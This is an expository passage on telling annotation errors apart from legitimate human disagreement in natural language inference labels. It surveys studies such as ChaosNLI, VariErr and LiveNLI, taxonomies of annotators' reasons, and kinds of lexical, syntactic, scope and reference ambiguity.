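When four annotators label a pair neutral and a fifth labels it entailment, the fifth may have clicked the wrong button or may have noticed a reading that the others missed. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, introduced the term *human label variation* in 2022 for differences between labels that have valid reasons behind them. An *annotation error* is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. Telling the two apart requires knowing the annotators' reasons, but most datasets record only their labels.

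Collecting more votes shows which label is more popular, but it doesn't remove annotator error. If every annotator mislabels a tenth of pairs, a thousand annotators will still split about 900 to 100 on a pair with one right answer. A minority that persists as votes are added could therefore consist entirely of errors, and other evidence is needed to tell whether it reflects legitimate disagreement.

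### Clusters on a sliding scale

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, examined how judgments were distributed to see whether they reflected annotator error or legitimate disagreement. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 online workers. Workers moved a slider, rather than choosing a label, to show how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. The slider ran from definitely false (−50) to definitely true (+50), and the middle meant that the premise left the matter open. Workers did not see the numbers. The instructions gave the example of a woman on a beach, who was certainly outside, certainly not in her living room, and might or might not have brown hair.

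Pavlick and Kwiatkowski discarded 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings correlated poorly with other people's, and another 37 who gave too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers also rescaled each person's ratings within a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because some people push a slider to the ends and others stay near the middle.

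Their argument is that if a pair has one true answer and people only miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should pile up around one point in a bell curve. A hard pair would have a wider curve, but still a single peak. If people hold two different views, there should be two peaks. They therefore fitted two models to the ratings of each pair. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture,

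p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …,

where each N is a bell curve with its own center μ and spread σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The fitting procedure could use as many curves as the ratings seemed to need, including just one.

A mixture of two bell curves is more flexible than a single curve and can easily fit accidents of the data, so the study held back ten ratings per pair and checked which model gave them the higher probability. Suppose half the raters sit near +1 and half near −1, with a spread of 0.3 within each camp. The single curve centers on 0, where there are no raters, and has a spread of about 1.04. If a held-back rating is +1, the single curve gives it a density of 0.24 and the mixture gives it 0.66. But if the two camps were an accident and the held-back rating is 0, the single curve gives it 0.38 and the mixture only 0.005.

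The two models did equally well on most pairs, so most pairs had a consensus. Where the models differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the held-out ratings better. About 20% of the pairs had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and pairs rarely had more than two substantial curves. In one pair with two peaks, the raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

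Missing context is an obvious explanation, since people who read an isolated sentence have to fill in the surroundings themselves. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise with a related word, such as an opposite or a more general term, and they varied how much of the text the raters saw:

| What raters saw | Variance of the ratings | Advantage of the mixture on held-back ratings |
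|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Disagreement increased with context, though the last two figures in the right-hand column don't differ significantly. Given only the words, raters mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned toward contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for single words, but with a longer text they also guess what the writer means, and these guesses vary more.

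The paper describes this part of the work as exploratory. Reading a paragraph is more tiring, which could explain the higher variance, though tiredness alone shouldn't produce two peaks. The paragraphs were also just the text surrounding the sentence in Wikipedia, and nobody chose them to answer the question that divided the raters. A paragraph that said whether people picnic on the canal boats would presumably have reduced the disagreement.

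### What two clusters can't show

The held-back ratings came from the same pool of workers as the others. They show that another sample of similar people would split in much the same way, which rules out random noise. They don't show that both camps are right, because many people can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, Ana tests positive for a very rare disease. Many readers would put "Ana has the disease" far to the right, and those who do the arithmetic would put it far to the left. The ratings would form two clean peaks, and a fresh sample would reproduce them, even though one camp is wrong.

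Two peaks can also come from how people use a slider. The examples in the instructions sat at the two ends and in the middle, so a person who thinks "probably" has to decide whether that is closer to "definitely" or to "open". If some raters round up and others round down, their ratings will form two clusters even if they all have the same opinion about the sentences. That would still be a real disagreement, but about how strict to be.

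The 20% figure could be too low as well as too high. With about 39 ratings per pair, a weight of 0.2 corresponds to roughly eight people, so smaller minorities don't count, however good their reasons. Because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski balanced their sample across datasets and labels, the figure isn't an estimate for any one dataset or for ordinary text.

### A hundred labels for each pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 of them for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. They called the dataset ChaosNLI. (It also covers 1,532 items from a related task, in which people choose the likelier of two explanations.)

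The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't treat it as a sign of careless work. They screened workers with easy pairs, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. Newcomers had to get five of these right before they could start, then at least 75% right in a training round. About one in ten later items was also an easy pair, and workers had to keep getting at least 75% of these right. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the later checks blocked 14%. Those who stayed eventually got about 92% of the easy pairs right. Even in this dataset, then, if a label got five votes out of 100, all five could be mistakes.

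Larger minorities are harder to attribute to error, because they tend to reappear when new people label the same items. Nie and colleagues took 200 items from each part of the dataset and had 100 new people label them. The new majority label matched the old one on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items, and the shares of the three labels were also close. On a distance measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the two crowds were 0.06 apart for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI, while an even three-way split was more than 0.3 from the first crowd's labels on both. Some difference is unavoidable, because two samples of 100 from an evenly divided population typically differ by about seven percentage points.

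Unlike the slider, a label distribution doesn't show how sure each annotator was. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Perhaps there were two camps, each sure of its answer. But the instructions told people who felt uncertain to pick the best category anyway, so all 100 may have been undecided.

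### Why the rates don't carry over

Nie and colleagues found that when 100 new annotators labeled each pair, the majority label differed from the original gold label on 24.97% of the SNLI pairs and 31.77% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair where the labels differed, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators had chosen entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

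These rates apply only to pairs that were already in doubt. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs whose gold label had only three of the five original votes, about 15% of the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI (the sets that researchers use to compare models during their work). Such a vote is the least reliable kind. Suppose a share p of all annotators would choose entailment for a pair, a smaller share q would choose neutral, and nobody would choose contradiction. Five random annotators vote 3–2 for entailment with probability 10p³q² and 3–2 for neutral with probability 10p²q³. The fraction of all 3–2 votes that go to the less popular label is therefore

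10p²q³ / (10p³q² + 10p²q³) = q / (p + q) = q.

If a quarter of people favor the less popular of two labels, that label will win a quarter of the 3–2 votes. Replacing five annotators with a hundred would then change the gold label on about 25% of such pairs, even if nobody made a mistake. This calculation is simplified, because some pairs had votes for all three labels and one of the five votes was usually the writer's own. But the way the pairs were chosen should still produce a rate of roughly this size.

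The changed labels make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the full MultiNLI development set. These figures are probably a little too low, since relabeling would also change some pairs with four or five matching votes. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had all agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, so there was some disagreement even on these pairs.

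Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found much larger differences when they cut their slider into three equal bands and compared the most common band with the original label. The two differed on 21% of the SNLI pairs and 29% of the MultiNLI pairs. But rating on a slider is a different task from choosing one of three labels, and their pairs came from the training sets, where most SNLI pairs have only the label given by the person who wrote the hypothesis.

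### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Neither experiment collected reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected them in two rounds, using 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators each give every sentence pair one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each label, or answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label (yes, no or "I don't know"). The researchers count a label as an error on a given pair if none of the annotators who chose it said yes to their own reason for it.

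One pair has the premise that the price of newspaper preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit on the price. A third chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", presumably having misread the cents as dollars. Everyone, including the third annotator, rejected this reason in the second round. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that reason too. The entailment and contradiction labels therefore both count as errors.

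Across the 500 pairs, the annotators had used 878 labels, counting a label once per pair however many people chose it. By this rule, 129 of them (14.7%) were errors:

| Label | Before the second round | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 53 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 23 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 53 | 25% |

The paper also reports that annotators identified errors on 188 of the 500 items. Only 129 labels were erroneous, so 188 can't be the number of items with an erroneous label. It probably counts the items on which an annotator rejected at least one of their own reasons.

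Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so much disagreement remained. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reports that, of the 333 pairs that received more than one label in the first round, 117 had at least one error. For the other 216, about two-thirds, at least one person still stood by each label.

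The proportion of error to legitimate disagreement surely depends on the annotators and the task. Trained experts who judged proof steps by detailed written rules disagreed mostly because of slips. The VariErr annotators, by contrast, judged pairs that Nie and colleagues had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

### Finding errors without a second round

The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first, so a faster way to find errors would be useful. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested several by ranking the 878 labels from most to least suspicious and checking how many of the 129 errors ranked near the top. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, repeated the test with four openly available language models, which wrote their own reasons for each label and then scored those reasons. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, is 100 when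 all the errors come first.

| How the labels were ranked | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| How readily a small model learned the label | 22.8 | 24 |
| Best openly available model (Zuo and colleagues) | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4's scores for the annotators' reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| Number of votes among ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 | 35 |
| Number of votes among the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
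| Number of times the other annotators said yes | 46.5 | 47 |

Seven of the twelve set-ups that Zuo and colleagues tried came within two points of random order. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and using the small model to break ties. GPT-4 and the four open models are old by late 2026, and newer models may well do better. But the last row suggests that the target is hard to predict. Even other annotators who had read the same sentences and reasons often accepted a reason that its author later rejected, or the reverse.

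Counting votes finds errors well partly because of how Weber-Genzel and colleagues define an error. They count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own reason for it. Annotators failed to confirm about 11% of their own reasons. If these failures were independent, a label chosen by one annotator would be an error about 11% of the time, and a label chosen by two about 1% of the time. Most errors would then be labels that few annotators chose, even if the reasons for popular and unpopular labels were equally good.

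Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict ChaosNLI's label distributions, once with all the VariErr labels and once without those judged to be errors. Without those labels, the predictions were further from the real distributions (0.25 against 0.17, where 0 is a perfect match). Some of the discarded labels may have been legitimate. Alternatively, the hundred ChaosNLI annotators may have made the same kinds of slip, so a model trained without those slips predicted their labels less well.

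### Whether people are fair judges of their own reasons

There is a good case for letting annotators judge their own labels and reasons. They know what they meant, and they can keep an unusual but sound reading that the others missed. Waiting a month and removing the names also makes it easier for them to reject a reason they would otherwise feel obliged to defend. If annotators can't make sense of their own reason when they reread it, that is strong evidence of a mistake.

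The opposite result is weaker evidence, because people can repeat their mistakes. Someone who ignores how rare a disease is will probably do so again a month later, and will approve the reason they gave. Choi found no statistically significant difference in the share of errors between pairs whose hypotheses contain words that complicate the logic, such as "not", "few" or "only", and pairs whose hypotheses don't. This could mean that such words don't cause more mistakes, or that people who misunderstand "few" misunderstand it again when they reread the sentence.

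Annotators who reject their own reasons haven't always discovered a mistake either. In the second round, they saw everyone's reasons at once. The one who had chosen contradiction for the preprints example may have realized that a minimum price doesn't imply a maximum, or may just have deferred to two colleagues who had agreed on a different label. Two of the other three annotators thought the contradiction made sense. Answering "I don't know" about one's own reason also counts as not confirming it. And because annotators were asked whether the reason suited the label, a sound label can be counted as an error if its reason is badly worded.

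How often people reject their own reasons also depends on the person. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the VariErr judgments with a statistical model and found that almost none of the variation came from the pairs rather than the annotators. They estimate that a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own reasons, one who is a standard deviation harsher rejects about 21%, and one who is a standard deviation milder rejects about 2%. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that an error rate of 14.7% partly reflects how strict these four people were with themselves.

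Chew and colleagues also found that the odds of annotators rejecting their own reasons were about a third lower on pairs the study classed as ambiguous. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times higher on those pairs, but that comparison is partly circular because the classification came from the annotators' own labels. Ambiguous sentences may really support more than one label, or they may just make any label easier to defend.

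Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried peer review, counting a reason as valid if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. Only 642 of the 878 labels pass this test, which would put the error rate at 27% instead of 15%. Agreement then rises to an alpha of 0.69, but a rise was almost inevitable because the test removes labels whose reasons most of the other annotators did not accept. It can also remove a correct label whose reason only one person understands, such as the chemist's reason for treating a compound's name and formula as the same thing.

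Peers differ in strictness too. Chew and colleagues modeled the chance that judge k accepts annotator i's reason on pair j as

log-odds = α + aᵢ + bₖ + cⱼ + dᵢₖ,

where α sets the average, about 90% acceptance. The other terms stand for the author of the reason, the judge, the pair of sentences, and how well this judge and this author tend to understand each other. Their standard deviations were 0.13, 1.08, 0.97 and 0.48. It hardly mattered who had written a reason, but a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of reasons on a typical pair, and one equally lenient about 97%.

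Chew and colleagues prefer to say that each annotator has a truth of their own, because judges differed so much and some judges and sentence writers agreed unusually often. If the variation came almost entirely from the sentences, they would conclude that everyone was aiming at one truth and that some pairs were hard. Their conclusion seems too strong for these numbers, since the sentences accounted for almost as much of the variation as the judges did, and a strict judge and a lenient one can agree completely about what the sentences mean and still give different judgments. Chew and colleagues concede that two people who regularly agree may share a bad habit rather than a perspective.

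### Which test catches which kind of split

The tests fail in different places, so it helps to compare how each would treat the common causes of a split:

| Cause of the split | Would a new crowd reproduce it? | Do people confirm their own reasons later? | Do colleagues accept the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | only as a small minority | no | no |
| A fallacy that many people share | yes | usually | if they share it |
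| Knowledge that few people have | if enough of the new crowd have it | yes | often not |
| Two defensible readings | yes | yes | usually |

The second round of VariErr is good at catching slips, which is probably why so few of the labels that two or more people chose count as errors. But when annotators share a fallacy, their answers look nearly the same as when a sentence pair has two defensible readings. Relabeling cannot separate these cases, so one has to examine the annotators' reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* and similar papers sort the VariErr reasons by kind, but the same kind of reason can be good in one case and bad in another.

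Counting the healthy and the sick people who test positive should settle whether Ana is probably ill. Readers who follow the count and still think she is have made a mistake, however many of them there are. No count can settle whether hippos that "come into conflict with people" attack them. Annotators on each side can give their reason, understand the other side's, and keep their label without making a mistake. VariErr's annotators read one another's reasons but never had to answer them, so the data can't show how many of the remaining disagreements would have ended if they had.

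## The reasons people give for different labels

Most datasets contain labels without the reasons for them, so researchers first tried to infer the causes of disagreement from the sentences. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 510 MultiNLI pairs for features that could lead people to different labels. Of these pairs, 450 came from ChaosNLI and had 100 labels each. In the other 60, no label had received more than two of the original five votes.

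### Ten sources of disagreement

They arranged the causes in three groups, according to whether the disagreement comes from the sentences, the guidelines that define the labels, or the person who applies them. For each category, the table gives a shortened example, the number of ChaosNLI pairs, and the share of those pairs on which at least 80 of the 100 annotators still agreed.

| Group | Category | Premise | Hypothesis | Pairs | 80+ agree |
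|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Lexical | Technological advances come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 124 | 18% |
| | Implicature | Some of the most authentic papyrus is sold at one village | That village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus | 24 | 13% |
| | Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed | 12 | 0% |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | Sir James nodded when told it was absurd | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 165 | 13% |
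| | Imperfection | "profit rather" | Our profit has not been good | 22 | 23% |
| Guidelines | Coreference | Nur Jahan's father was Mughal Prime Minister | Her husband was Mughal Prime Minister | 75 | 15% |
| | Temporal reference | They cannot restrict a release's timing after it is issued | They cannot restrict its timing | 12 | 25% |
| | Interrogative hypothesis | How did you get it? | How did you get your hands on this object? | 15 | 20% |
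| Annotator behavior | Accommodating minimally added content | 58% of the beds are empty | 58% of the beds are empty, said the report | 51 | 25% |
| | High overlap | In the townsfolk's mouths, it sounds convincing | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 8 | 0% |

*Lexical* pairs depend on what a word means or how two words relate. In one, a speaker complains that a place, probably a stadium, isn't large enough and that about forty thousand people squeezed in. The hypothesis is that it doesn't hold many people. Three annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and none chose neutral. In *probabilistic enrichment*, an annotator assumes something likely but not certain, such as that a nod expresses agreement. *Imperfection* covers typos and fragments.

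In *coreference* pairs, the guidelines don't make clear whether the two sentences concern the same person, thing or event. For example, if one sentence says that Nur Jahan's father was Prime Minister and the other says that her husband was, they contradict each other if only one man held the office, but both could be true if the men held it at different times. Questions are hard to label because they are neither true nor false, so the usual labels have no clear meaning for them. Annotators still had to choose a label, and for the premise "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

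The annotator-behavior group covers habits that seem to make people choose entailment when the hypothesis doesn't strictly follow. When a hypothesis added "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment, although the phrase is new information. Only 32 did so when the hypothesis added "American" to "current history", and only seven when it added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook additions that are far from the main point of the sentence. Another possible explanation is that the guidelines don't specify whether trivial additions matter.

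A pair can belong to several categories, and the table counts 508 category assignments in total. About 68% of these concern sentence meaning, 20% the guidelines and 12% annotator behavior. Better guidelines could probably remove more disagreement than the 20% suggests. A rule that a hypothesis must be certain, not just likely, would settle many of the 165 probabilistic-enrichment pairs if annotators applied it consistently.

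Both researchers independently categorized 110 of the pairs. They shared at least one category on all but four, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, with partial credit for overlapping sets of categories. This is fairly good agreement, though both had graduate training in linguistics and one had trained on the other's guidelines. They found no source of disagreement in 11 of the first 400 pairs, where an average of 84 annotators per pair had chosen the same label.

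The categories describe reasons people might disagree, but people don't always disagree when one applies. For example, electronics are only one kind of technology, but 82 annotators accepted the inference about waves.

A split in labels, like the one on ChaosNLI's parachute pair, can come from shared uncertainty or from two firm opinions. Jiang and de Marneffe give an example of each. The 63 people who chose entailment for Sir James's nod and the 35 who chose neutral may all think he probably agrees. In the example about the timing of the release, each annotator may be certain but have a different moment in mind.

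### Whether a program can predict a split

Jiang and de Marneffe trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to sort sentence pairs into entailment, neutral, contradiction and a fourth class, "complicated", for pairs that had divided annotators. In its best run, it labeled 813 pairs in the test set complicated and was right about 492 of them, out of 771 complicated pairs in total. A second version could choose any combination of the first three labels. It chose exactly the right set for 69% of the pairs with one label, 46% of those with two and 11% of those with all three.

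These results probably overstate the program's accuracy, because the researchers left out ChaosNLI pairs whose majority label received between 60 and 80 votes, which should be the hardest to classify. Newer models may do better. But Jiang and de Marneffe trained the programs to predict only whether people would split and over which labels, not why.

### Reasons from the person who chose the label

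Several older datasets contain written reasons, but their makers fixed the label first and then asked people to explain it. An annotator who would have chosen neutral may have had to explain why a pair is an entailment, so the explanations show how one could defend a label rather than why anyone chose it. These datasets also leave out the labels that lost the vote. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, therefore had the same people choose the labels and explain them, which they call *ecologically valid* explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), cites a finding that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with.

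The LiveNLI dataset has 1,415 explanations for 122 MultiNLI pairs, written by 48 native English speakers. At least ten people explained each pair. They could choose several labels and were asked to avoid stock phrases such as "Just because X doesn't mean Y" and instead describe the circumstances in which X would not mean Y.

For 110 of the pairs, Jiang and de Marneffe had already guessed the causes of disagreement. A LiveNLI researcher categorized the causes again using the annotators' explanations. The kinds of cause were broadly similar, but alpha between the two sets of categories was only 0.30. Part of the gap arose because the list of categories had changed, and only one person did the second categorization. Still, trained linguists who look only at the sentences seem unable to tell reliably why people disagree on a particular pair.

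The change to the list concerned the *question under discussion*, the question that a reader takes a sentence to answer. In one example, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators asked whether the following was large, while others accepted that it was and asked whether his stance was the reason. The labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction.

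This category applied to 28 of the 122 pairs and replaced both categories in the annotator-behavior group. People who had seemed to skip part of a hypothesis may have decided that it wasn't the main point. This account is more charitable and probably better for many pairs, but someone who skips a phrase by accident will also leave it out of their explanation.

The researchers found only six cases, on three pairs, where an explanation showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. This rate is far below the error rate in VariErr, but it includes only mistakes that the explanations revealed.

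People also chose the same label for different reasons, which Jiang and colleagues call *within-label variation*. They found it in about 13% of the pairs. In one pair, the speaker of the premise is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker had named winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction because someone who dislikes dead plants probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because a person can be tired of both seasons.

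### Sorting the explanations

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiTEx*, classified explanations instead of sentence pairs. Their categories record what an annotator relied on:

| Group | Category | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing |
| | Syntactic | a change of sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| | Semantic | how the meanings of words are related |
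| | Pragmatic | what the text implies or presupposes |
| | Absence of mention | something the premise doesn't mention |
| | Logical structure conflict | a clash between conditions, or words like "only" |
| World knowledge | Factual | everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| | Inferential | customs, norms and usual causes |

One study used 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three explanations of its gold label. Splitting some of the longer explanations brought the total to 3,108. Two trained people sorted a separate set of 201 explanations into categories and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. A small language model trained on half the main set matched the human sorter on 70% of the other half, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common category.

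In 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category, although everyone was explaining the same label. The share was 78% for entailment and 48% for neutral. People's reasoning differed less than these figures suggest, because the sorting is sensitive to wording. For example, two annotators gave what looks like the same argument about a premise in which a person stands outside with a pile of coconuts. One wrote that being "with" the pile implies being near it, and the sorter put this under semantic. The other wrote that if the person is with the pile they are near it, and the sorter put this under inferential knowledge.

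Hong, Chen and colleagues extended the sorting to explanations of differing labels from LiveNLI and VariErr in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025). On samples of 100 explanations from each dataset, kappa between two sorters was 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr. Individual annotators favored different kinds of reasons. One LiveNLI worker appealed to inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Of the four VariErr annotators, one pointed to an absence of mention 44% of the time and another 28%.

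Two people who gave the same kind of reason mostly chose the same label, but two who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that we can learn more about disagreement from reasons than from labels. Some of this pattern comes from how the categories are defined, though. An explanation counts as "absence of mention" when it points out something that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, which is almost the definition of neutral.

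The exceptions are cases where people understand the sentences in the same way but choose different labels. In one LiveNLI example, the premise is that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two workers objected that the text doesn't state this. One chose neutral, and the other chose contradiction, presumably because they thought a hypothesis the text doesn't state should be called false.

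Words like "not", "every" and "most" seem to matter little. Choi found that such features explain only a few percent of the variation in entropy among ChaosNLI pairs. On 498 VariErr pairs, the mix of LiTEx categories was also much the same whether or not the hypothesis contained such words.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that the neutral label itself causes some of the disagreement. Instructions for annotators define it loosely, as "neither" in some datasets and as "might be correct" in others. An annotator may choose it after finding no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, which the paper calls *true neutral*, or after finding strong reasons for both, which it calls *conflicting neutral*. The label for one SNLI pair depends on whether two embracing people face the same way. They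 face opposite ways in an ordinary embrace, but the same way if one holds the other from behind. SNLI gave this pair no gold label.

They measure agreement on a pair as

A = votes for the most popular label / all votes,

so a vote of three to two gives 0.6. In their SNLI and MultiNLI data, neutral is the most frequent majority label among pairs with A below 0.8 and the least frequent among pairs with A = 1. The two meanings could explain this, but so could neutral's position between the other labels. People who disagree about whether support is strong enough for entailment will split between entailment and neutral, and those who disagree about contradiction will split between contradiction and neutral.

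Nighojkar and colleagues tested their idea by training five language models to sort pairs into four classes. The models did better when they split neutral into high-agreement and low-agreement classes than when they put all disagreement in a single class, like Jiang and de Marneffe's "complicated". Splitting entailment or contradiction in the same way also worked better than the single class. The experiment therefore gives a reason not to group all disagreement together, but little evidence about neutral in particular.

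The test also used split votes as a stand-in for conflicting neutral, but five people may split because each sees a reason for only one side. Nighojkar and colleagues concede that annotators' reasons would be a better basis. LiveNLI has at least one clear mismatch between split votes and conflicting neutral. The premise is that a museum displays some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. One annotator chose both entailment and contradiction, because a museum needs thousands of visitors to stay open, but they might come for something else. All five original annotators had chosen neutral.

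### The two steps of the van proof

The earlier objections to the proof about the bakery's van fit Jiang and de Marneffe's categories, which also suggest a new one, about timing:

| Step | Point in dispute | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The van weighs four tonnes, so it is a heavy vehicle | How much a vehicle must weigh to be "heavy" | Lexical |
| 2. The bridge is closed to heavy vehicles, so the van cannot cross | Whether "cannot" means "is forbidden to" or "is unable to" | Lexical |
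| | Whether the bakery has an exemption | Probabilistic enrichment |
| | Whether the closure will still be in force when the van arrives | Temporal reference |

"Heavy" is vague and "cannot" is ambiguous, but they share a category because Jiang and de Marneffe found such cases hard to tell apart. A prover would have to treat them differently. It could replace "cannot" with "is not allowed to", but for "heavy" it would need a limit in tonnes that the checkers accept.

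Checkers who reject step 2 may also do so for different reasons. If one objects to "cannot" and another to the missing fact about exemptions, a prover given only their matching verdicts may fix one problem and leave the other.

A checker may find step 1 undecided because there are good reasons both for and against calling the van heavy (conflicting neutral), and step 2 undecided because nothing in the text bears on exemptions (true neutral). More information about the bakery would settle the question of exemptions, but it wouldn't settle whether the van is heavy, because the checker already knows its weight.

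## Ambiguous words, structures and references

The van proof contains a vague word, "heavy", and an ambiguous one, "cannot". A sentence can also simply leave out a detail, which makes it neither vague nor ambiguous. There is a rough test for each case:

| Property | Definition | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | two or more distinct meanings | Tom is at the bank | One can affirm and deny the sentence about the same situation without contradiction: Tom is at the bank of the river and not at the bank that holds his money |
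| Vagueness | one meaning with no sharp limit | The van is heavy | In some cases, a person who knows every relevant fact still can't say whether the word applies |
| Lack of detail | one meaning that leaves something open | Ruth has a sibling | One more fact fills the gap, and a denial covers every way of filling it: if Ruth has no sibling, she has neither a brother nor a sister |

Linguists also test for ambiguity with phrases like "so did", which normally carry over the meaning of the earlier phrase. "Tom went to the bank, and so did Ruth" sounds like a joke if he went fishing and she went to deposit money. "Tom has a sibling, and so does Ruth" is fine even if he has a brother and she has a sister.

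These tests work less well when one reading implies the other. "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each of them has a spouse. The first reading implies the second, so one could say either that the sentence has two meanings or that it has one meaning that leaves out who is married to whom.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid this question in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* by counting a sentence as ambiguous if it has plausible readings that would give a sentence pair different labels. This definition is convenient for checking proofs, because the checker can ignore readings that don't change the verdict. But it also covers cases that the tests above would probably not count as ambiguous, such as whether "half of all Americans" means exactly half or about half.

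### Four kinds of ambiguity

The label for each of these pairs depends on how its sentences are read. The sheet example comes from *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022). The others are from Liu and colleagues, slightly shortened.

| Kind | Premise | Hypothesis | Readings and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A person is folding a sheet | A person is folding a piece of paper | sheet of paper: entailment; bedsheet: contradiction |
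| Syntactic | This seminar is full, but interesting seminars are being offered next quarter too | There will be more interesting seminars next quarter | more seminars that are interesting: entailment; seminars that are more interesting: neutral |
| Scope | The novel has been banned in many schools | The novel has not been banned in many schools | many schools have not banned it: neutral; it is false that many have banned it: contradiction |
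| Reference | It is March, and they plan to marry next December | They plan to marry next year | December of next year: entailment; the coming December: contradiction |

*Lexical* ambiguity arises when a word has several meanings, and *syntactic* ambiguity when the same words can be grouped in different ways. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". If the budget applies only to thrillers, the program should return every horror film, but if it applies to both genres, the program should return only the horror films with that budget.

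*Scope* ambiguity arises when a sentence contains two logical words and either could apply to the other. If B(x) means that school x has banned the novel, the hypothesis in the table means either

many x: ¬B(x), or ¬(many x: B(x)).

Suppose that 400 of a country's 1,000 schools have banned the novel, and that 400 counts as many. The other 600 haven't banned it, so the hypothesis is true on the reading "many x: ¬B(x)" and false on the reading "¬(many x: B(x))". The premise that many schools have banned the novel contradicts the second reading but leaves the first open, because it doesn't specify how many schools haven't banned it.

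In *reference* ambiguity, a pronoun, name, description or date could refer to more than one thing. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Anna told Susan to look out the window", followed by "She saw that the rain had stopped". The hypothesis that Anna saw this would be labeled entailment if "she" is Anna and neutral if "she" is Susan.

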